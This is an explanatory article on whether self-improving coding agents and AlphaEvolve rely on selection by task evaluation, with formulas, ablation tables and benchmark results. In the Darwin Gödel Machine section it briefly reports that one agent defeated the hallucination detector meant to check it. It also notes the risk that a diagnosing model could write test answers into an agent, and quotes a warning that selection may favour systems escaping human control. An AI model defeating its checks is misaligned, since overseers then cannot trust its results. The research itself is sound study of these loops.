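# Do self-improving AI systems still depend on selection by evaluation?

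## What is being asked, and where can selection enter a self-improvement loop?

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Parts of this loop are now routine engineering. Language models revise their own answers, train on data they have generated and rewrite the software that runs them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers on the subject from 2024 to 2026, 74% of which appeared in 2026.

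A recurring question in this literature is whether a self-improving system will always need some test that keeps good revisions and discards bad ones, as evolution does. The alternative is that a system that can reason about its own weaknesses might simply fix them and pass on the fixed version, much as an engineer revises a design.

### The agent and its successor

Most of the systems in the dispute are agents. An agent combines a foundation model, which is the large pretrained model that reasons and writes the code, with a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model act repeatedly toward a goal. A model that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense.

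The scaffold is text and software, so an agent that can write code can also edit its own scaffold and run the edited copy. That copy is the successor, and it can make the next edit. A lineage is a chain of versions, each made by modifying the one before. Retraining the foundation model costs far more than editing the scaffold, and experiments with coding agents usually leave the model unchanged. In a more ambitious version of the loop, agents help design and train the next foundation model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the endpoint of this development "closing the loop".

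Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, put this in a compact notation. An agent is a pair A = (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the model's parameters and Σ for the scaffold. One round of self-improvement is then

Aₜ₊₁ = IMPROVE(A₀, …, Aₜ; Sₜ)

where Sₜ is whatever information the update draws on. It might contain scores on a set of tasks, logs of failed attempts, written criticism or the results of a software check. Much of the argument about selection is an argument about what has to be in Sₜ.

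### One edit and two ways to pass it on

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. The researchers gave the first agent an editing tool that could only overwrite whole files. To correct one line in a two-thousand-line file, the agent had to write out all two thousand lines again, with many chances to damage something. A later version had a tool that could show a chosen range of lines and replace a chosen piece of text.

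That edit is a directed change, meaning one proposed for a reason by a system with some idea of what will help. A random mutation to the characters in the tool's code would nearly always have broken it.

Once the new tool exists, a person or program has to decide what to do with it. Under deliberate inheritance, the designer judges the tool good and installs it, and every successor inherits it without anyone comparing how the old and new versions perform. Under selection, the system keeps, copies or drops variants according to how they do on some test or comparison. For example, it might run both versions on the same fifty programming tasks and build on the one that solves more. The same directed change can be adopted either way, so evidence that an edit was well reasoned does not show whether selection occurred.

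A stated reason also doesn't guarantee that the edit addresses the problem that prompted it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model usually reads the log of one failed task and proposes an improvement to the agent. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, found in the public logs that three different failures, in two code repositories, had all led to the same proposal to let the editor change a range of lines. Across 145 modifications, the new agent solved the task that had prompted the edit 8.3% of the time, and its parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The difference is within noise, and it provides no evidence that the edits targeted the failure the model had read about. The edits may still have been useful. A line-editing tool helps with almost any task, and an edit that fixed all failures equally would look untargeted by this measure.

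An agent could also correctly identify a tool it needs but implement it badly. Zhang and colleagues report that different ways of building the same finer-grained editing tool can lead to very different performance.

### The Lamarckian picture

The same contrast appears in the history of biology. In Darwin's account, variation arises without regard to what the organism needs, and selection preserves the useful variants. In Lamarck's, organisms acquire useful changes during their lives and pass them on. Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, restated Lamarck's scheme as three conditions: the environment causes a heritable change, the change affects specific genes, and it helps against the factor that caused it. They found a real case in CRISPR-Cas, a bacterial defence system that copies a fragment of an attacking virus into the bacterium's genome, so that its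 descendants inherit the resistance. The line-editing tool fits these conditions fairly well. Trouble with whole-file edits prompted a change to the editing tool, and the change relieved that trouble.

Lamarckian inheritance does not sort useful acquired traits from harmful ones. Zachar, Máté and Számadó (2024), in *Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection*, point out that bodies also acquire baldness and missing teeth, which inheritance alone would pass on just as faithfully. They were criticising a model in which a population adapts without selection, and they showed that it adapts because its makers allowed only beneficial changes into it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, make a similar assumption openly in a mathematical comparison of Darwinian, Lamarckian and "agent-directed" evolution. Their Lamarckian learner closes a fixed share of the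 gap to the best behaviour in every generation, so by construction it never learns the wrong thing. Natural selection still operates in all three of their models, and the agent-directed one adds an external evaluator that picks the best of several variants.

A defender of deliberate inheritance can reasonably answer that a model reasoning about code is much more likely to make good changes than a body losing its teeth. If nearly all of the model's changes are good, the occasional bad one may not matter much. Measurements are needed to show whether present systems are anywhere near that reliable.

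### Five places for a filter

A filter is any step that lets some changes through a self-improvement loop and stops others, and selection on task scores is one kind. Filtering can happen in the training that shaped the model that proposes changes, in that model's reasoning, in a validity check, in the scores that steer the search, or in the final choice of what to use.

Selection enters during training, before the loop starts. The model that proposes a line-editing tool learned from code that people had already debugged, kept and published. Developers often train such models further on scored answers. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a line of work that trains models on their own solutions after a verifier, or the model itself, has filtered or rewarded those solutions. So when a model's first guess about its own scaffold is good, earlier selection is part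 of the reason.

The model also discards ideas while it reasons. Zhang and colleagues instruct their diagnosing model to list potential improvements and then choose one of high impact, so the others are dropped before anyone builds them. ELITE, a system by Ren and colleagues, first implements several ideas separately, then reads the resulting programs and combines the parts that seem compatible into one successor. In a run they examined closely, ELITE included the main mechanisms of 25 out of 41 eligible proposals in a combined version. It left out the other 16 based on reading the code, without using a task score.

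A validity check is a cruder, pass-or-fail test that a variant runs and keeps its basic functions. ELITE's checks compile the code, import its modules and try out the main sequence of steps. The check does not measure how well the variant performs, so a worse one can pass. In the same ELITE run, the score fell twice across five accepted updates, although it rose overall.

Task evaluation means running a variant on tasks and scoring the results, which can then guide the search. Ren and colleagues call this "evaluate-and-select". A high score may only make a variant more likely to become the parent of the next one, or qualify it for a longer round of testing, so the search need not pick a single winner. Task evaluation is also the compute-heavy filter, since testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N runs, and a single run on a software task can be long.

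The last filter is the final pick, the choice of which variant to use once the search is over. A company makes this kind of choice when it decides whether to release a new model. The final pick cannot change which variants the search produced, but it can make an aimless search look purposeful, as when someone makes forty random edits and shows only the best result.

A test acts as a filter only if someone acts on its result. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), an audit of studies that claim self-improvement, distinguishes the development signal, which guides a loop's choices, from an audit made outside those choices. Such an audit usually uses a held-out test, with tasks that played no part in guiding the search. Only 60% of the studies reported a result on tasks they had not used for any selection. In the other 40%, readers cannot cleanly tell whether an agent is better or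 has adapted to its test.

### The weak question and the strong one

The original question has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is whether any filter remains in a self-improvement loop. The strong version is whether task performance must steer the search or, in the notation above, whether Sₜ must contain the variants' scores.

The answer to the weak question is almost certainly yes. It would be no only if the proposing model had not been shaped by filtered training, implemented every idea it generated, and passed every result, working or not, to the next generation. No system described here comes close to meeting these conditions. If training counts as a filter, using a foundation model is enough to make the answer yes, and the useful question is which filters a given loop relies on and how much each contributes.

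The strong question is still open, but experiments can address it. Results from ELITE count against a yes to the strong question and in favour of a yes to the weak one. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering problems, ELITE raised its starting agent's performance from 60.0% to 85.6% without scoring any candidates during the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which did use scores, reached 86.7% from the same start. Task scores were therefore not necessary for a large gain, at least in that setting. But when Ren and colleagues also removed the validity checks, ELITE's average over three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the 62.7% it started from.

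Most of the disagreement comes from mixing the two. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes as a law that "the domains self-improvement can enter are the domains that can be checked". If checking includes testing that the code still runs, ELITE fits the law. If it means scoring performance on tasks, ELITE is a counterexample. On the other side, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* says that evolvable AI will inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. This claim is about where changes come from. It does not rule out selection, and the same announcement warns that selection will favour systems that escape human control.

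Definitions add to the confusion. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as producing a better version, "where 'better' is defined by some evaluator". Under that definition, showing that a system has improved does require evaluating it, but the evaluation need not happen inside the loop. Ren and colleagues measured their agents after the search had finished and never fed the scores back into it.

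### From proof to testing

The first rigorous design for a self-improving machine had no use for task scores. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts out with axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function, which puts a number on expected future success. A built-in searcher then looks for a candidate rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

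utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of leaving the code as it is

If the Gödel machine keeps its current code, it also continues searching and may find better rewrites later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for an alternative, as well as better than the current code. The machine rejects every change that lacks a proof, which is a very strict filter, so the answer to the weak question is yes. But no trial runs on tasks steer it, so the answer to the strong question is no.

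The difficulty is finding the proofs. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, however much computing power is available. A realistic machine also has limited time to find its proofs. Some should be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a much-used subroutine is worth the time it takes to install the change. Proving that the line-editing tool helps would be harder, because it would require axioms for how a huge trained network will behave when given an unfamiliar tool in the middle of an unfamiliar task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool that suits one setup and confuses the agent in others, and they conclude that proving most changes beneficial is "impossible in practice". Their system runs each new agent on programming benchmarks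 instead. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, also relies on evaluating its candidates.

A variant can do well on a few dozen tasks by luck, so testing carries a risk of error that a valid proof does not. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to recover some of the rigour of proof. Their system accepts a change only when the evidence for it is strong enough, and it limits the risk of wrong acceptances over the whole run, not just at each step. A stricter limit lets fewer mistakes through, but it also rejects more real improvements or requires more testing to confirm them.

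## How does the Darwin Gödel Machine decide which changes are passed on?

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses test results where Schmidhuber's design used proofs. It starts with a single coding agent and builds an archive of earlier variants, from which it can choose new parents. A new agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores no better than its parent. Its score mainly affects how often the system chooses it as a parent.

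### One iteration

Each iteration produces one new agent. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents that score well and have few children. It then looks through the log of a task the parent failed for a weakness that explains the failure.

Zhang and colleagues describe the parent as analysing its own logs, but in their experiments a separate model, OpenAI's o1, did this. o1 received the parent's code, the log from a benchmark task, the parent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's official tests for that task with their results. It was instructed to propose one improvement that would help in any code repository and to write it up as a GitHub issue, the usual format for requesting a fix or feature. The parent then received the issue as an ordinary programming task, except that it had to change its own code.

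Because o1 was shown the official tests, it could have proposed writing the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and saw no sign of this. In a separate run, however, one agent defeated the detector that checked it for hallucinations.

The diagnosis, the proposal and the edit are all directed. Selection happens when the system draws a parent, and again after the child is finished. The child must first pass a validity check. In the main run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems in Python projects, only 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest.

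The Darwin Gödel Machine tests agents in stages because testing is expensive. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Each child first attempts 10 tasks as a validity check, mainly to show that it can edit code at all. Children that pass attempt 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive is tested on 200 in total. On Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in six programming languages, an agent must solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to attempt the other 50.

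These thresholds determine how much testing an agent receives, and a low-scoring agent stays in the archive as long as it works. The extra tests make the top agents' scores more reliable. If the tasks were a random sample, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200.

The task runs also produce the failure logs that o1 reads. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, Sₜ contains both logs and scores. A version of the system that ignored the scores would still have to run tasks to get the logs. Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents and held them fixed, so the agents cannot edit them.

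### How a score turns into children

The parent-choice rule uses two numbers for each agent: α, the share of tasks it solves, and n, how many of its children can edit code. It combines them into a weight w:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + n)

w = s × h

An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first line turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that rises most steeply around α = 0.5, and the constant 10 sets how steep the rise is. The second line halves the weight after one working child, cuts it to a third after two, and so on. Broken children do not lower a parent's weight. Agents with perfect scores cannot be parents, since they have no failures left to study.

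An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has an s of 0.5 and an h of 1/5, so its weight is 0.100. An agent that solves 30% and has no children has an s of 0.119 and an h of 1, so its weight is 0.119. The weaker agent is therefore about 1.2 times as likely to be the next parent. If neither had any children, the stronger agent would be about 4.2 times as likely as the weaker one. An agent that solves no tasks can still be chosen, but it is only about 1/75 as likely to be chosen as an agent that solves 50% and has the same number of children.

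This selection is soft, because the rule favours high-scoring agents at first but favours them less as their children accumulate. In the SWE-bench run, the line of descent that led to the best agent included two children, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line at iteration 4. Because the scores are noisy, some of the apparent drop may have been bad luck, but a strict rule would still have rejected the agent.

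Zhang and colleagues also tried a greedy version that always used the highest-scoring agent as the parent. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, while the version with the standard rule reached 50.0%. On Polyglot, the greedy version reached 30.0% and the standard version 38.0%.

The constants suit the scores agents were getting at the time. With the midpoint fixed at 0.5, the curve is nearly flat at high scores, so an agent scoring 90% would have only about 3% more weight than one scoring 80% with the same number of children. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces the fixed midpoint with the average score of the three best agents so far. The midpoint then rises as the archive improves, so differences in score among the best agents continue to affect selection meaningfully.

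### Results with models from 2024 and early 2025

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each benchmark. For SWE-bench, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both edited the agents and solved the tasks. For Polyglot, the same model edited the agents, and OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, solved the tasks. The models never changed, so all the gains came from changes to the scaffold.

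The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had checked, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. These scores are now out of date; Ren and colleagues' later run of the same system, on the newer SWE-bench Pro, started above 50.0%.

The tasks used to measure the 50.0% score had also guided the search, so it is not a held-out result. All 200 tasks came from three Python projects, Django, Sphinx and Astropy. The Polyglot benchmark gives some idea of how searching on a small set affects scores. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the subset used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so most of the gain remained, but the subset had exaggerated it.

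Tests on the other benchmark are better evidence because the search had never used those tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The gain was small in the other direction, with the best agent from the Polyglot run scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished scaffolds with other models. The changes found by the SWE-bench search helped these models too. They raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, a bigger gain than with the model used in the search, and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. The Polyglot scaffold helped much less, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count these results among the signs that the improvements generalise, but gains of about one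 percentage point are too small to show much. The Polyglot search may have found changes that mostly helped o3-mini.

### What happened without an archive

Two further versions each lacked one part of the system. The first had no archive and always edited the latest agent that still worked. The second kept the archive, but the starting agent did all the editing.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset | New agents that could edit code (SWE-bench) |
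|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always edits the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The version without an archive passes on deliberate changes with little more than a validity check. o1 proposes a reasoned change, the agent makes it, and the new agent replaces its parent if it can still edit code. The system still runs tasks and records scores, but the scores don't affect which agent it edits next. This version gained three percentage points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot.

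Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to a bad edit that made later improvements harder. In the full system, a damaged agent is one of many, and the system will probably select a different one next. In a single line of descent, the damaged agent is the only one available, and it has to write the next edit. Because o1 was a separate model and did not get worse, the damage would have mainly affected the agent's ability to carry out o1's suggestions.

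A rough calculation shows how reliable the edits would have to be. On SWE-bench, the line accepted about 26 edits in a row (32.5% of 80 new agents). If each accepted edit had a 10% chance of doing serious harm, the chance that none of the 26 did would be 0.9²⁶, or about 6%. At a 2% risk per edit, it would be about 59%. These figures are too pessimistic because a later edit might repair the harm, but the risk still grows with every change that nobody compares with the version it replaced.

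The table also suggests that the agents in the line may never have started getting better at changing code. If they had, we would expect more of their children to work, but the rate of working children was 32.5%, the same as when the starting agent did all the editing. The samples are small, and the result doesn't show whether good edits were rare or whether bad ones kept undoing them.

Removing the archive took away several things at once, so the gap between 23.0% and 50.0% can't be attributed to selection alone. The system lost score-based parent choice, along with the ability to return to an earlier version, to try several edits of the same agent, and to keep different designs going side by side. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for two variants that would help separate these effects. One is an archive with parents drawn at random, regardless of score, which would keep everything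 except score-based parent choice. The other is a single line of agents that undoes any edit that lowers the score, which would keep selection but have very little variety.

The greedy version, which can return to its best agent after a failure, scored 16.7 points more than the version without an archive. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from being able to abandon a bad change, and less from exploring lower-scoring agents. But the greedy version uses scores to decide where to return, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of scores from the effect of backtracking.

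A run of the full system also cost more, at about $22,000 compared with about $10,000 for a run without the archive. Both made 80 agents, so most of the extra money probably went on testing, because more of the full system's new agents worked and qualified for the longer tests. The full system could also choose its best agent from dozens, while the version without the archive kept only its latest. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot and got a mean score of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They report no repeats for the version without the archive, so its failure could partly reflect one unlucky early edit.

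All of this was with a model from October 2024, and some later single-lineage runs with stronger models have succeeded.

### The same comparison in *Hyperagents*

*Hyperagents*, which first appeared in March 2026, repeated the archive comparison outside coding, with five runs of each version. A hyperagent is a program with one part that solves tasks and another that proposes and makes changes, and it can edit both parts. In the version without an archive, each new hyperagent automatically replaced its predecessor as the parent.

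Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave the system two kinds of task. It had to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and it had to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. During the search the robot had to walk forward, and in the held-out test it had to raise its body as high as possible.

The median test score was 0.710 on paper review and 0.372 on robotics with the archive, compared with 0.0 and 0.116 without it. The starting agent had scored 0.0 and 0.060, so the typical run without an archive made little or no progress. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because the runs were repeated and both differences were statistically significant.

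Without the archive, the 95% interval for the median ran from 0.0 to 0.560 on paper review and from 0.0 to 0.348 on robotics. Because there were only five runs, at least one must have reached about the upper end of each interval. A single line of descent could do fairly well, but it usually didn't, and the archive made success much more dependable.

The zeros on paper review also make the agents look worse than they were. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so the first improvement was learning to use the right one. A later edit that broke the format could bring the score back to zero. An archive is especially useful against this kind of failure because the system can return to a version from before the break.

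### Does a better coder make a better editor?

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses scores on coding tasks to choose parents, on the assumption that these scores also measure how good an agent is at improving itself. This seems reasonable because editing an agent is a coding task.

When the starting agent did all the editing, the system reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, 11 points less than the full system, and its gains tapered off early. This appears to support the assumption, but *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* classes this kind of comparison as a test of whether letting the editor change is worthwhile, not whether the editor got better at editing. The full system also differs in that later parents edit their own code and the whole search takes a different path. To test editing ability alone, one would give an early agent and a late agent the same code to improve and compare the results.

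Researchers have run such tests on other systems, with mixed outcomes. The audit describes one on AIDE², in which an agent the system had discovered and a human-designed agent each ran the improvement process from the same start. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, a result AIDE²'s developers called inconclusive.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues got a clearer result when they took the change-making part of hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, and used it to improve a basic agent for grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. After 50 iterations the median gain was 0.620, compared with 0.0 when the original change-making part worked on the same agent. Some of the gain came from fixing the format of the basic agent's answers, which was again wrong at the start. Still, the evolved part managed this in a new field, and the original mostly did not. The change-making part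 can therefore improve, but this doesn't mean that an agent's task score measures how well it makes changes.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores predict future improvement. After a search had finished, they compared the score the system had used to judge each agent with the best average score that any of that agent's descendants had reached.

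The correlation between an agent's score and its descendants' performance was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, with more weight on agents that had more test results. Both figures are weak on a scale where 0 is no prediction and 1 is perfect prediction, even though the system gives high scorers more chances to have children, which should make their best descendants look better. Some strong agents led to no improvement, and some mediocre ones had very good descendants.

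The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It adds up every test result in the clade:

estimated promise = tests passed in the clade / tests run in the clade

Suppose agent A passes 3 of 10 tests and each of its two children passes 6 of 10. Its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, has passed 15 of 30, or 50%. Agent B passes 5 of 10, but each of its two children passes only 3 of 10, so its clade has passed 11 of 30, or 37%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be about four times as likely to choose B as the next parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose A, whose children passed more tests than it did.

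The system tends to choose agents whose clades (the agent and its descendants) have high pass rates, but the choice is partly random. For each agent, it draws a number from a probability distribution centred near the clade's pass rate, then edits the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so its agent sometimes gets the highest draw, which lets the system gather more results from that clade. As the budget runs out, the distributions narrow and the choices follow the pass rates more closely.

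The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates making agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the early ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one task at a time and can switch to a more promising agent after any result. It makes a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents. At the end, it picks a final agent based on that agent's own results, ignoring those of its descendants.

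Wang and colleagues found a correlation between the new measure and the best descendant's score of 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. They left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, because including them would have made the prediction partly circular.

The gain in final performance was smaller. From the same starting agent and with 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot they scored 30.5% and 27.1%. The difference in computing time was larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot, partly because it ran edits and tests in parallel without waiting for each batch to finish.

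A longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The agent also improved on those tasks in a related benchmark that the search had not used, but by less, from 34.8% to 40.1%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true promise of every clade could make the same accept-or-reject decisions as the original Gödel machine, which searches for proofs. The result assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs uses no resources and that every edit uses the same amount. The true promise is an average over the ways the search might go, and no system knows it in advance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine must estimate it by producing and testing descendants, so it improves on its predecessor by making more use of selection.

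*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps this way of choosing parents but changes the directed step. Earlier systems based each edit on one attempt at one task. The new system can also compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage. A weakness that appears in both tasks is more likely to be a real flaw in the agent, and the other agent's success can show what the first was missing. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised a Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The comparisons need no extra test runs, because the archive already holds the attempts. But those attempts came from earlier test runs, so these better-informed edits still depend on task evaluation.

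## How does AlphaEvolve use its evaluator, and is it a self-improvement loop?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors modify their own code. AlphaEvolve modifies other programs, such as one that packs circles into a square or one that schedules jobs in a data centre, while its own code stays the same. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the need for an automatic evaluator as the system's main limitation, because it rules out problems whose solutions a computer cannot score.

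### One turn of the loop

The user provides a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also provides an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better.

AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with other programs as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, background on the problem and an instruction to suggest an improvement. A language model replies with a set of edits, each of which quotes a piece of the parent's code and gives its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the new program and adds the program and its scores to the database. The 2025 experiments used the fast model Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones.

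These edits are directed. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model adds three blocks of layers to an image classifier that already has three, reasoning that a larger network could learn more complex features. The rest of the loop is close to ordinary evolution. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and, in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe it as a loop that "mimics natural selection".

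Evaluation can take a lot of computing, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of it on a single candidate. The user can therefore arrange the tests in a cascade from easy to hard, so that a program reaches the harder tests only if it does well enough on the earlier ones. This resembles the staged testing in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity, and AlphaEvolve can add these grades to the scores or use them to discard programs.

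### Islands and cells

If the database kept only the highest-scoring programs, the prompts would soon fill with near-copies of one program. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve avoids this with an algorithm inspired by two older schemes, MAP-Elites and island models, but they do not give its exact rules.

MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells according to their features and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mentions length and complexity as examples of such features. If the cells divide programs by length, MAP-Elites keeps a short program that scores 2.60 even if a long one scores 2.63, because they are in different cells. It drops a second long program that scores 2.62. The short program may contain an idea that becomes useful later.

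An island model divides the programs into populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. One population can get stuck on a poor idea without affecting the others, and a good idea can still spread.

Scores therefore affect which programs stay in the database and which appear in later prompts. AlphaEvolve's database is more selective than the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, which keeps every agent that can still edit code. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which builds on AlphaEvolve, describes a database that ranks programs by measures such as score and diversity and deletes some when it is full.

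Selection also affects the directed step, because the surviving programs are the examples the model learns from. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, which gives the model a wider range of ideas.

### Packing circles in a square

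One of the problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A simple attempt is a five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1, plus a circle of radius 0.041 in one of the gaps, for a total of 2.541. The best previously known packing had a total of 2.634, and AlphaEvolve found one with 2.635.

For problems like this, AlphaEvolve usually evolves a program that searches for packings. Each program receives the best packing found so far and a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve it. Its score is the total for the best packing it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore produce a program that tries millions of packings with little computation. Programs that make large rearrangements tend to do well early on, but those that make fine adjustments tend to replace them later.

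The evaluator only has to look at the packing. If circle i has its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, it checks that

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, for every circle

√((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²) ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ, for every pair of circles

and then returns r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆.

A packing of 26 circles must meet 104 conditions for the sides of the square and 325 for the pairs of circles. If it meets them all, the packing itself proves that its total is achievable, however strange the program that found it. Unlike a coding agent's score on 60 tasks, a packing's score can't be inflated by luck. No held-out test is needed either, since the packing is the result and nobody has to use the program on anything else. Computer arithmetic might let through a tiny overlap, but shrinking the circles very slightly fixes that. The check doesn't show that a packing is the best possible, and other researchers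 soon improved on AlphaEvolve's packing in the later decimal places. A brief new run by Georgiev and colleagues then overtook them.

An exact evaluator can still guide a search poorly if, for example, it gives every overlapping arrangement the same failing score, because the score then doesn't distinguish slight overlap from heavy overlap. When Georgiev and colleagues packed other shapes, such as hexagons, into the smallest possible container, they minimised the container's size plus a penalty that grew with the area of overlap. This allowed the search to pass through overlapping arrangements on the way to good ones. They set the penalty high enough that the best arrangements would have no overlap.

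Evaluators for practical software are usually less exact. Gorantala and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up programs that compute on encrypted data. Their evaluator first rejected candidates that gave wrong answers on test inputs or weakened the encryption, then measured how fast the rest ran on Google's AI chips (TPUs). Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve cut the time for one central operation from 10 to 4 milliseconds. But a program can pass tests on random inputs and still fail on a rare one, so a human programmer reviews the best program before merging it. Gorantala and colleagues say automatically checking whether the new code is equivalent to the old is an unsolved research problem.

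### What the ablations show

Novikov and colleagues ran five versions of AlphaEvolve, each with one component removed or weakened. They tested all five on finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and two of them also on kissing numbers. A kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in a given dimension.

| Version | What changed | What it mainly weakens |
|---|---|---|
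| No evolution | The model always receives the starting program | Building on earlier results |
| No context in the prompt | The model gets no added background on the problem | Directed change |
| Small model only | One small model writes all the edits | Directed change |
| No meta-prompt evolution | The model cannot suggest changes to its own instructions | Directed change |
| No full-file evolution | Only one function in the program can change | The range of possible changes |

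All five ablated versions did worse than the full system, averaged over three runs. The paper plots these results as curves without giving exact figures. We can't use them to calculate what percentage of the improvement comes from directed change and what percentage from selection, because removing either one makes the other less useful. Better proposals give the evaluator more to choose from, and better choices give the model more to work with.

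The "no evolution" version removes inheritance as well as selection, so it doesn't test selection alone. Each proposal starts from the same program, and good edits can't accumulate, which matters a great deal for hard problems. AlphaEvolve took 15 rounds of edits to produce its program for finding a way to multiply two four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than an algorithm that Volker Strassen published in 1969. A fairer test of deliberate inheritance would let every new program replace its parent without comparing their scores, but Novikov and colleagues don't report one.

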